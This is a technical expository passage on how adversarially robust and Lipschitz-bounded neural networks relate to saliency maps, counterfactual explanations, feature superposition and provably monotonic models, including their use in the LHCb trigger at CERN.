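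### Maps that resemble the image

In the maps of robust networks, much of the original picture reappears. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured this resemblance with the alignment

α(x) = |x·∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖,

which is the length of the image vector multiplied by the absolute cosine of the angle between image and map.

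In a linear classifier without a bias, the alignment equals the image's distance to the decision boundary, so the classifier becomes more robust exactly when its map looks more like the image. For example, the image (3, 4) has length 5. With weights (1, 0), it is 3 away from the boundary. With weights (0.6, 0.8), the map points in the same direction as the image, and the distance to the boundary is 5, the largest possible.

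A bias breaks this link. Adding −4 to the second classifier's score moves the boundary to a distance of 1 but leaves the alignment at 5. The link can also fail in a ReLU network, whose score is a linear part, x·∇f(x), plus a part that comes from the biases and jumps at the creases. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) proves the related result that, for several classes, the distance to the boundary can't exceed the length of the image plus a term for the biases.

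Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST with gradient penalties of different strengths and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven strengths. They attacked 1,000 images per network to estimate the distances. In both sets of networks, the median alignment rose with the median distance, though on MNIST it eventually levelled off.

For individual images, alignment and distance were highly correlated on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. A network can therefore have better-aligned maps on average even though the alignment of a single map doesn't indicate how robust that prediction is. The researchers attribute the difference to nonlinearity. As the penalty grew, the linear part made up more of the ImageNet networks' scores, and the link between the medians became stronger. On MNIST, the linear part dominated until the median distance reached about 2.4. Its share then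 fell below half, at about the point where alignment stopped rising.

Alignment is a weak standard for an explanation. A program that returned the image itself as the map would get a perfect score for every network. Etmann and colleagues also warn against equating alignment with interpretability. Black pixels have the value 0, so marking a missing stroke in a handwritten digit does not raise a map's alignment. Storing the digits as black on white, and adjusting the first layer to match, would change the alignment without changing any predictions.

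### Maps and the nearest decision boundary

A better standard is the direction in which the smallest change to the input changes the prediction. In a linear classifier, the gradient gives this direction exactly because it is perpendicular to the decision boundary. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is perpendicular to where the boundary would be if the linear piece around the image extended forever. If the function bends between the image and the real boundary, that boundary may lie at a different angle.

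*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) uses the stability of the gradient map to bound how far it can differ from the gradient at the nearest decision boundary. If the map changes by at most λ per unit of distance and the boundary is a distance r from the image, the difference is at most λr. With λ = 5 and r = 0.1, it is at most 0.5. Low curvature makes λ small, but robust training also makes r larger, so the bound shrinks only if curvature falls by a larger factor than r grows.

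The nearest boundary point was estimated with a combination of strong attacks. On ImageNet, the average difference between the two gradients was 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.41 for one trained against attacks of length 3. On CIFAR-10, the difference fell from 59.9 to 1.23. These figures also depend on the gradients' lengths, since two vectors of length 1 can't differ by more than 2, so some of the drop probably comes from robust networks having shorter gradients. The comparison also uses only the predicted class's score, whereas the true perpendicular to the boundary is the gradient of the difference between two classes' scores.

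Wang and colleagues then checked whether the maps highlighted the objects in 1,500 ImageNet photographs, using hand-drawn boxes around the objects. The box contained 47% of the plain gradient map for the ordinary network and 60% for the robust one. But the overlap between the box and the pixels with positive values was 0.33 for both. Within the ordinary network, maps closer to the boundary gradient tended to score higher on these two measures (correlations of 0.46 and 0.40), but not on two others (−0.19 and 0.07).

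Some boxes miss objects, and others include a lot of background. The boxes also can't measure fidelity. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map should highlight the water.

People who can't retrain a network can still use its decision boundary to explain its output. Wang and colleagues find the nearest adversarial example and average the gradients along the straight line from it to the image. For the ordinary network, this put 54% of the map inside the box, compared with 50% for integrated gradients from a blank image and 55% for SmoothGrad. For the robust network, it put 74% inside, compared with 65% for integrated gradients and 62% for SmoothGrad.

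### Testing what a map suggests

A map can also suggest a prediction about the network that can be tested without gradients. Zhang and Zhu noticed that the maps of adversarially trained networks followed the outlines of objects. If these networks rely on shape, changing the texture of a photograph should reduce their accuracy less than that of normally trained networks.

Researchers redrew test images in the style of paintings, which changes the local texture but keeps the overall shapes. They then took the images each network had classified correctly before the change and measured the share it still recognised. On Tiny ImageNet, an ordinary network recognised 7.3% of these redrawn images and an adversarially trained one recognised 21.1%. On Caltech-256, another set of object photographs, the figures were 16.8% and 22.5%.

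Adversarially trained networks are less accurate to begin with, so Zhang and Zhu also tested an ordinary network undertrained to a similar accuracy. It recognised only 7.2% and 9.8% of the redrawn images, which rules out lower accuracy as the explanation. This result is better evidence for the maps than their appearance is, but it supports only the general claim about shape, not the importance of every bright pixel.

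### Why the gradients of robust networks look meaningful

Researchers call gradients "perceptually aligned" when they make sense to people. If a program changes an image step by step to raise an ordinary network's score for "dog", the result is usually a grainy version of the original. With an adversarially trained network, the image starts to look like a dog. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found the same effect with randomised smoothing in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, so it doesn't depend on adversarial training.

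In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation for why the gradients of robust networks look like parts of photographs. Real photographs occupy only a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Moving along this surface turns one plausible photograph into another, while moving off it adds something like static. They argue that robust networks learn to ignore changes that leave the surface, so the remaining gradient points along it.

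For example, suppose each image has two pixels. The first varies and determines the answer, while the second is always 0 in real images. The functions x₁ and x₁ + 3x₂ then fit the data equally well. But x₁ + 3x₂ has the gradient (1, 3), so its gradient map shows the irrelevant pixel as three times as important as the useful one, and an attacker can change the output by altering that pixel.

They prove in their first theorem that, for very small random noise, the share of the network's response that comes from leaving the surface equals the off-surface component's share of the gradient's squared length. Both shares are 9/10 in the example. So removing the unwanted sensitivity is the same task as cleaning up the gradient.

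Adversarial training and gradient penalties reduce sensitivity in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues use the ordinary loss to explain why they would mainly remove the unwanted part. In the example, reducing the weight on x₁ makes predictions worse and so raises the loss, while reducing the weight on x₂ doesn't. The penalty therefore removes the weight on x₂ first.

The argument so far explains why a gradient looks like part of a photograph, but not why it would highlight the object and ignore the background. Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which doesn't. In their second theorem, they prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier are zero on the distractor. To test whether robust networks behave similarly, they added the letter A to MNIST digits as a distractor. An ordinary network was already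 less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

The division between signal and background doesn't always exist. If beaches usually appear behind boats, the background is part of the signal, so even a perfect classifier's map might cover most of the picture. That map would be correct but not very helpful.

In a related account, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) finds that the set of inputs a network recognises as a given concept has far too many dimensions, so most of those inputs look like noise to people. These sets have fewer dimensions in more robust networks.

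### Three regimes of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, noise and adversarial training, each at many strengths. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to estimate which directions lie along the data surface. Their reference for meaningful gradients was a diffusion model, which gives the direction that makes an image more probable. They compared each ResNet's gradients with the diffusion model's using LPIPS, a measure that matches human judgements of visual similarity fairly well.

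All three methods went through the same regimes as their strength increased:

- **Weak robustness.** The network is accurate but still reacts strongly to changes that leave the surface, and its gradients look like noise.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** The network ignores most of those changes but still responds to changes along the surface. It remains accurate, and its gradients look most like the diffusion model's. The name refers to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible one for the data.
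- **Excessive robustness.** The network also stops responding to changes along the surface, including those that should alter the answer. Accuracy drops steeply and the gradients become less meaningful again.

The two-pixel example shows how the last regime begins. If the loss is squared error, the first pixel has variance 1, and the penalty is λ times the squared slope, then the best weight on x₁ is 1/(1 + λ). That is about 0.99 when λ is 0.01 but 0.2 when λ is 4, so a strong penalty suppresses the useful pixel as well. Someone raising the penalty to get better maps should therefore watch accuracy on unaltered validation images and stop before it falls sharply.

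Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training favours changes off the surface, and that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the best classifier. The stand-in is imperfect because it also models the background. A close match shows that a gradient looks like natural image content, but not that it identifies the evidence for the class. A later paper by other researchers, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), cites their account as a reason for using adversarially trained networks.

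### Does training for better maps make a network robust?

If making a network more robust improves its gradient maps, training it to produce better maps might also make it more robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* by giving each training image a target map. The loss rewarded a small angle between the network's gradient and the target, and penalised the gradient's length. Most of the targets came from an adversarially trained network, either as raw gradients or as SmoothGrad maps with the weakest values set to zero.

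The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The shuffled targets contain the same values as the robust network's SmoothGrad maps, but in random positions.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attacks of length 80/255 | Changes up to 8/255 per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, no targets | 85.4 | 59.0 | 2.5 |
| SmoothGrad targets from an ordinary network | 84.4 | 53.8 | 1.8 |
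| Shuffled targets | 85.7 | 58.2 | 1.9 |
| Raw gradient targets from a robust network | 85.4 | 62.5 | 8.2 |
| SmoothGrad targets from a robust network | 85.7 | 63.7 | 14.3 |
| Adversarial training | 90.3 | 75.1 | 25.4 |

Against the weaker attacks, most of the gain came from shorter gradients, since shuffled targets worked about as well as the Jacobian penalty. Meaningful targets added another 5.5 points. They helped much more against the stronger attacks, where accuracy rose from 1.9% to 14.3%.

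An MNIST experiment supports the view that the content of the targets matters. As Noack and colleagues shuffled more of each target's pixels, accuracy under attack fell even though the gradients also became shorter. Shorter gradients alone should have made the network more robust.

This still doesn't establish that a readable map makes a network robust. The best targets came from a network that was already robust, so the new network may have copied what that network had learned. Noack and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad targets usually worked better than raw gradients from the same network. In one MNIST test, the new network was more accurate under attack than the network it learned from (41.2% against 32.1%). On CIFAR-10, however, smoothed maps from an ordinary network gave less robustness than shuffled ones. The tests also relied on one type of gradient-based attack, so gradient masking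 could have inflated the results.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly for perceptually aligned gradients and report significant robustness on several datasets and architectures. Networks with better alignment were more robust, and adding the same objective to adversarial training also improved robustness. In contrast, the network in the experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues described earlier became no more robust. It learned to produce edge-like maps, but its gradients flipped sign from pixel to pixel. The result seems to depend on whether training controls the whole gradient or only its appearance.

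### Changing the map without changing the prediction

The most serious objection to gradient maps is that adding the same function to every class score can change the gradients without changing the predictions. Suppose two classes have scores of 2 and 1, which give probabilities of 73% and 27%. Adding 50 times the value of the top-left pixel to both scores doesn't change the probabilities for any image, but that pixel now dominates each score's gradient. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) concludes that the gradient of a single score is meaningless on its own.

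Training can produce a network that predicts well but has misleading gradients. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes image classifiers trained so that their gradients mark a patch in the top-left corner. These classifiers were as accurate as ordinary ones, but their gradient maps were uninformative, and SmoothGrad and GradCAM did not help. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a similar result for text, obtained by merging a second model into the original. The merged model's gradients highlighted the first word or very common words, while its predictions hardly changed. Integrated gradients were the hardest to manipulate.

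Neither robust training nor the loss-gradient penalty prevents this for the gradient of a single score, because adding the same function to every score changes neither the loss nor the attack used in training. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) states that a robust classifier's gradients resist arbitrary manipulation because the attack depends on them. That is a good argument only for the gradient of the loss, which the attack follows.

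Limiting the whole Jacobian does constrain the added function. In a 1-Lipschitz network with ten classes, the average of the ten score gradients has length at most 1/√10, or about 0.32, so no shared function can dominate the maps as the top-left pixel did above.

For other networks, the simplest solution is to map the difference between the top two scores, which cancels any function they share. This map shows what separates the predicted class from its closest rival, which an attacker also needs to know. Etmann and colleagues computed both this map and the usual one, and this one takes no longer. Many evaluations, including that of Bhusal and colleagues, still use only the predicted class's score, so their results may not carry over to a network deliberately trained to mislead.

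## Reading counterfactuals, features and global rules from smooth models

Some smooth networks can be used to find how an image would have to change to get a different answer, or to find rules that hold for all images. A saliency map of one image provides neither. These uses are possible only because the networks' designers combined the limit on slope with something else, such as a special loss or an extra linear term.

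### A loss that pairs up two classes

A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that the network puts in a different class, with changes that show a person why. If a photograph shows someone with a closed mouth, the counterfactual for "mouth open" should show them with parted lips. The network also puts an adversarial example in a different class from the original, but usually for no reason a person can see.

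Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, argue that the two coincide in 1-Lipschitz networks trained with a particular loss, which they call optimal-transport networks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the sign of a single score f(x) gives the class. The loss is

(mean score of negative examples) − (mean score of positive examples) + λ · mean of max(0, m − y·f(x)).

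The difference between the means pushes the scores of the two classes apart. The last term is a hinge loss with weight λ and target margin m. Without it, the loss can produce a poor classifier even on a toy problem.

Optimal transport is the problem of moving one set of points onto another with the least total travel. To see the connection, suppose both classes have the same number of examples, and pair each positive example x with a negative example z. In a 1-Lipschitz network, f(x) − f(z) can't exceed the distance ‖x − z‖. The gap between the mean scores therefore can't exceed the mean distance between partners, whichever pairing we choose. A classical theorem, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, states that the best f reaches this limit for the pairing with the shortest mean distance. That is possible only if

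f(x) − f(z) = ‖x − z‖

for every pair. The hinge term gives some examples more weight in the pairing, but the equality still holds.

### Where the gradient points

The score can't change by more than 1 per unit of distance, so the equality holds only if the score falls at exactly that rate all the way from x to z. The gradient at x therefore has length 1 and points directly away from z. Moving against the gradient leads straight to z, x's partner in the other class.

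The same argument gives the nearest point on the decision boundary. Suppose x = (3, 4) has a score of 2 and its partner z = (0, 0) has a score of −3. They are 5 apart, and the gradient at x is (0.6, 0.8). Moving 2 units against the gradient leads to (1.8, 2.4), where the score is 0, and moving another 3 units leads to z. No boundary point is closer to x, because the score can't fall by 2 over a shorter distance.

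In an ordinary network, the smallest change that flips a prediction often exploits a local flaw in the boundary. Here that change is the start of a path to a real example of the other class, so Serrurier and colleagues call it a counterfactual. The example paired with x need not be the closest one, because the pairing minimises the mean distance over all the examples. The path is a straight line through pixel values, so an image halfway along it blends two photographs and may not look like a plausible photograph.

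These results assume that f minimises the loss exactly, but a trained network only approximates the minimiser. The result about the boundary also requires a minimum distance ε between the classes and a margin m below 2ε. Serrurier and colleagues checked the theory on two concentric Koch snowflakes, and the predicted steps ended on the boundary. In their earlier work, stronger attacks on such networks found the same changes as a single gradient step, as the theory predicts.

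### Counterfactuals for faces and pets

Following the gradient on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, opened or closed mouths and added moustaches and hats. On photographs of cats and dogs, the changes suggested that the network relied mainly on eye colour and nose size. A heat map could have highlighted the eyes and nose, but could not have shown that eye colour and nose size mattered.

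The published face counterfactuals move 5, 10 or 20 times the theoretical distance to the boundary. Changes that just reach the boundary are probably too faint to see, so the pictures are better evidence of the direction of a change than of how large it must be to alter the network's decision.

Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge that the method produced no significant counterfactuals on ImageNet. The theory covers two classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each score separates one class from all the others, so there is no single class to move towards. The method is therefore better suited to yes-or-no questions.

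### Maps from optimal-transport networks

The saliency maps did improve on ImageNet, as the table shows for two versions of ResNet-50.

| | Ordinary network | Optimal-transport network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 67% |
| Fidelity of the saliency map | 0.004 | 0.240 |
| Instability of the saliency map | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Agreement with human attention | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Training time | 1 | 3 to 6 times as long |

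To measure fidelity, a program replaces random groups of pixels, each covering a fifth of the image, with random values. It then correlates the importance that the map gives those pixels with the resulting drop in the score. Instability is 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps of slightly different copies of an image, so the rank correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.40. That is still low for anyone relying on a map's ranking of the pixels.

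The gain in fidelity depends on the details of the test. The scores were 0.147 and 0.049 when zeros replaced the missing pixels, and 0.091 and 0.080 for cats and dogs with the original test. Serrurier and colleagues report that SmoothGrad maps of the optimal-transport networks are almost the same as the plain maps, yet the SmoothGrad maps had a fidelity of only 0.001 on ImageNet. This may be because the plain maps use absolute values while the SmoothGrad maps keep the signs. If so, the 0.240 score depends heavily on how the map treats signs.

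The comparison with human attention uses ClickMe, a dataset in which people marked the important parts of about 200,000 ImageNet images. A score of 1 means a network's maps agree with people's as well as people agree with each other. The optimal-transport network scored higher than a ResNet-50 trained to match the human maps (0.44). A version with twice as many parameters reached 0.57, with 70% accuracy. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 0.33, the same as an ordinary ResNet-50, so robustness alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

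An explanation can agree with people's judgments without being faithful to the model, so BlockMNIST, where the informative block is known, is a fairer test. For an ordinary network, 42.5% of the brightest 5% of pixels fell in the uninformative block, compared with less than 1% for an optimal-transport network. Adversarial training did equally well.

### Pictures of what a network has learned

Feature visualisation changes an image step by step to raise a class score, and it gave dog-like pictures for adversarially trained networks. For the optimal-transport ResNet-50, the results included recognisable goldfish and butterflies, while those for the ordinary network were too noisy to identify easily. Srinivas and colleagues note that robust classifiers can also generate simple images, remove noise and fill in missing parts, although they were trained only to classify.

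Serrurier and colleagues show only a few such pictures, without a measurement. The pictures represent whole classes and reveal little about the neurons in the middle of the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, cite an older finding that individual neurons in adversarially trained networks more often correspond to concepts that people recognise. They attribute this to less superposition in these networks.

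### Features that share neurons

In this research, a feature is a pattern that the network has learned to detect, such as fur or a wheel. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. With three features in two neurons, the best arrangement is three directions 120 degrees apart. Fully activating one feature then makes each of the others read −0.5 instead of 0. This interference does little harm if only a few features are active at a time.

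An attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap with the feature for "dog" by 0.05. Activating one of them by 0.02 adds only 0.001 to the dog feature, but activating all of them by that amount adds 1. The combined change has a length of about 0.63, and a change of that length to the dog feature alone would raise it by only about 0.63.

Gorton and Lewis tested this idea on a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstructs them. When they made the features rarer, the network represented more of them and became easier to attack. Adversarial training had the opposite effect, and average interference was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

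Counting the features in a real network is harder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of learned features. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis found that autoencoders using the same number of active features reconstructed the activations of more robust networks better. They infer that these networks have less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not features share neurons.

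In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but they do not show that it is the only cause. In a synthetic task, the attacks closely matched the directions predicted from interference (cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97). When the network had one dimension for each class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

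They also trained vision transformers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. When the last layer had only two dimensions, the predicted interference correlated at 0.89 with the attacks' side effects on the other classes. With ten dimensions the correlation was 0.16, so interference between classes in that layer explains much less about attacks when the layer has enough dimensions for all the classes.

### Does robust training leave fewer features?

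*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network lose its fragile features, which leaves more room for the rest. In one toy experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones at all four levels of sparsity tested. However, the attack had a length of about 1 (10% of the average input's length), while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. An attack that large can overwhelm any weak feature, so the result is less surprising than the exact match suggests.

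Tests on trained classifiers gave mixed results. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find each feature's share of a layer's total activation. The number of "effective features" is the exponential of the entropy of those shares. Four equally active features count as 4, but if one has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, they count as about 2.6.

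Adversarial training reduced the number of effective features by up to 60% in small networks that had to distinguish ten classes, but increased it by up to 100% when there were only two classes. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the late layers.

Having fewer features therefore can't fully explain why robust networks have clearer ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that robust training may instead replace shortcuts with richer features that make more sense to people, but they did not measure how understandable the features were. Their feature counts also depend on the autoencoder's settings, so they are more useful for comparing networks than as absolute numbers.

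None of these four studies compares the internal features of networks with and without a Lipschitz bound, so they provide only indirect evidence about smoothness. There is, however, a mathematical reason to expect a bound to affect these features. In the toy network, storing n features at full strength in m neurons requires a spectral norm of at least √(n/m), or 2.24 for 100 features in 20 neurons. A layer with a norm of at most 1 could store them at an average strength of no more than 0.45. A strict bound therefore reduces the benefit of superposition, but this doesn't show whether it also makes the features easier to isolate.

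Other ways of smoothing might pack features more tightly. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 in a vision transformer, the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the predicted interference and the attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay also lowers curvature, so it could give a network steadier gradient maps but more tangled features.

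### A rule that holds for every input

Sometimes people know in advance how an output should respond to an input. For example, a model should not predict a lower risk of loan default because an applicant has had more bankruptcies. A function that never decreases as an input rises is monotonic in that input.

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, guarantee this by adding a linear term to a network g with a limited slope:

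f(x) = g(x) + λ · (the sum of the inputs in which f should be monotonic).

The bound on g uses the 1-norm, so the slope of g with respect to each input lies between −λ and λ. Adding λ to the slopes for the chosen inputs moves them into the range from 0 to 2λ. With λ = 2, raising a chosen input by 1 never lowers the output and raises it by at most 4. Raising any other input by 1 changes the output by at most 2 in either direction. To make the output fall as an input rises, a program can reverse that input's sign.

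The guarantee holds even for inputs far from the training data, which no gradient map can offer. The bound on g has to be tight but not too restrictive, because g must have a slope of exactly −λ to cancel the linear term wherever the output shouldn't respond to a chosen input. Plain networks of bounded ReLU layers struggle to reach this bound, so Kitouni and colleagues use GroupSort instead.

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, explain why the 2-norm would work less well. For f to be flat in two chosen inputs at once, g must have a slope of −λ in each. That gradient has a 2-norm of 1.41λ, so a 2-norm bound of λ would forbid it. The 1-norm bound allows it because it limits each slope separately.

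In the 1-norm, a matrix can stretch a vector by at most the matrix's largest column sum of absolute values. The method therefore scales down each column whose sum exceeds a set limit and leaves the others unchanged. If the limit is 1, a column of 0.5 and −1.5 becomes 0.25 and −0.75. This takes very little computation, but it suits fully connected layers, not convolutions.

### Selecting collisions at CERN

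Kitouni and colleagues designed the method for LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. Its detector records about 30 million proton collisions per second, far more than it can store. Within moments, a system called the trigger selects the collisions to keep and permanently discards the rest.

The trigger looks for particles that contain a beauty or charm quark, which typically travel about a centimetre before decaying. In the simulated training data, decays much further away are mostly background, for example from particles that hit the detector itself, so an ordinary network learned to reject them. But physicists are especially interested in long-lived particles, because some theories of dark matter predict new ones. They wanted decaying further away to count in a candidate's favour, even at distances where most of the training data is background.

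Decision trees can follow the same rule, but their jagged boundaries cause sudden jumps in the share of particles they select, which complicates later measurements. The monotonic Lipschitz network has a smooth boundary and limits how much its output can change when the detector's calibration drifts. The version for the first stage of the trigger has four inputs and three layers of width 20, and runs four times as fast as the decision trees it replaced. In simulations of 24 beauty decays and 17 charm decays, it selected only slightly fewer wanted particles than an unconstrained network did.

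LHCb was using the method to collect data in 2022. *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes two more networks for the second stage. *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3* (2023) reports that these networks also replaced decision trees. One examines pairs of particle tracks and is monotonic in 4 of its 9 inputs, and the other examines groups of three tracks and is monotonic in 7 of its 17.

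On a simulated decay not in the training data, the network for pairs selected more of the highly displaced particles than an unconstrained network did, and about as many of the others. The share it selected still dipped at the greatest distances. Delaney and colleagues explain that the other inputs look more like background there, and the network can still respond to them. The guarantee applies when one input changes and the others stay fixed, but in real data several inputs usually change together.

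### Small models for decisions about people

Nolte and colleagues also tested monotonic Lipschitz networks on public datasets. The table compares their accuracy with that of an earlier method that penalises slopes in the wrong direction and then checks whether the finished network is monotonic.

| Task | New method | Parameters | Earlier method | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending within two years | 69.3% | 37 | 68.8% | 23,112 |
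| Predicting loan defaults | 65.4% | 753 | 65.2% | 8,502 |
| Predicting loan defaults from fewer inputs | 65.3% | 69 | – | – |
| Detecting disease from chest X-rays and patient data | 70.0% | 1,043 | 66.3% | 12,792 |

The X-ray figures leave out the parameters of the ResNet-18 that processes the images. The gains in accuracy on the first two tasks are tiny, but the new networks are far smaller. Someone could print all 37 parameters of the reoffending model on one page and trace how it computes a score. The benchmarks measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether people understand these models better.

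The rules also have to be right. Nolte and colleagues note that the reoffending data comes from an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that the investigators found to be racially biased. A monotonic model can follow its rule for every defendant and still reproduce bias through its other inputs. Kitouni and colleagues also warn about inputs that are tied together. If one input always falls when another rises, the data can't show what happens when only one changes, and requiring the output to rise with both may give unwanted results. More data won't correct a wrong rule, because the most the network can do is ignore the input the rule applies to.
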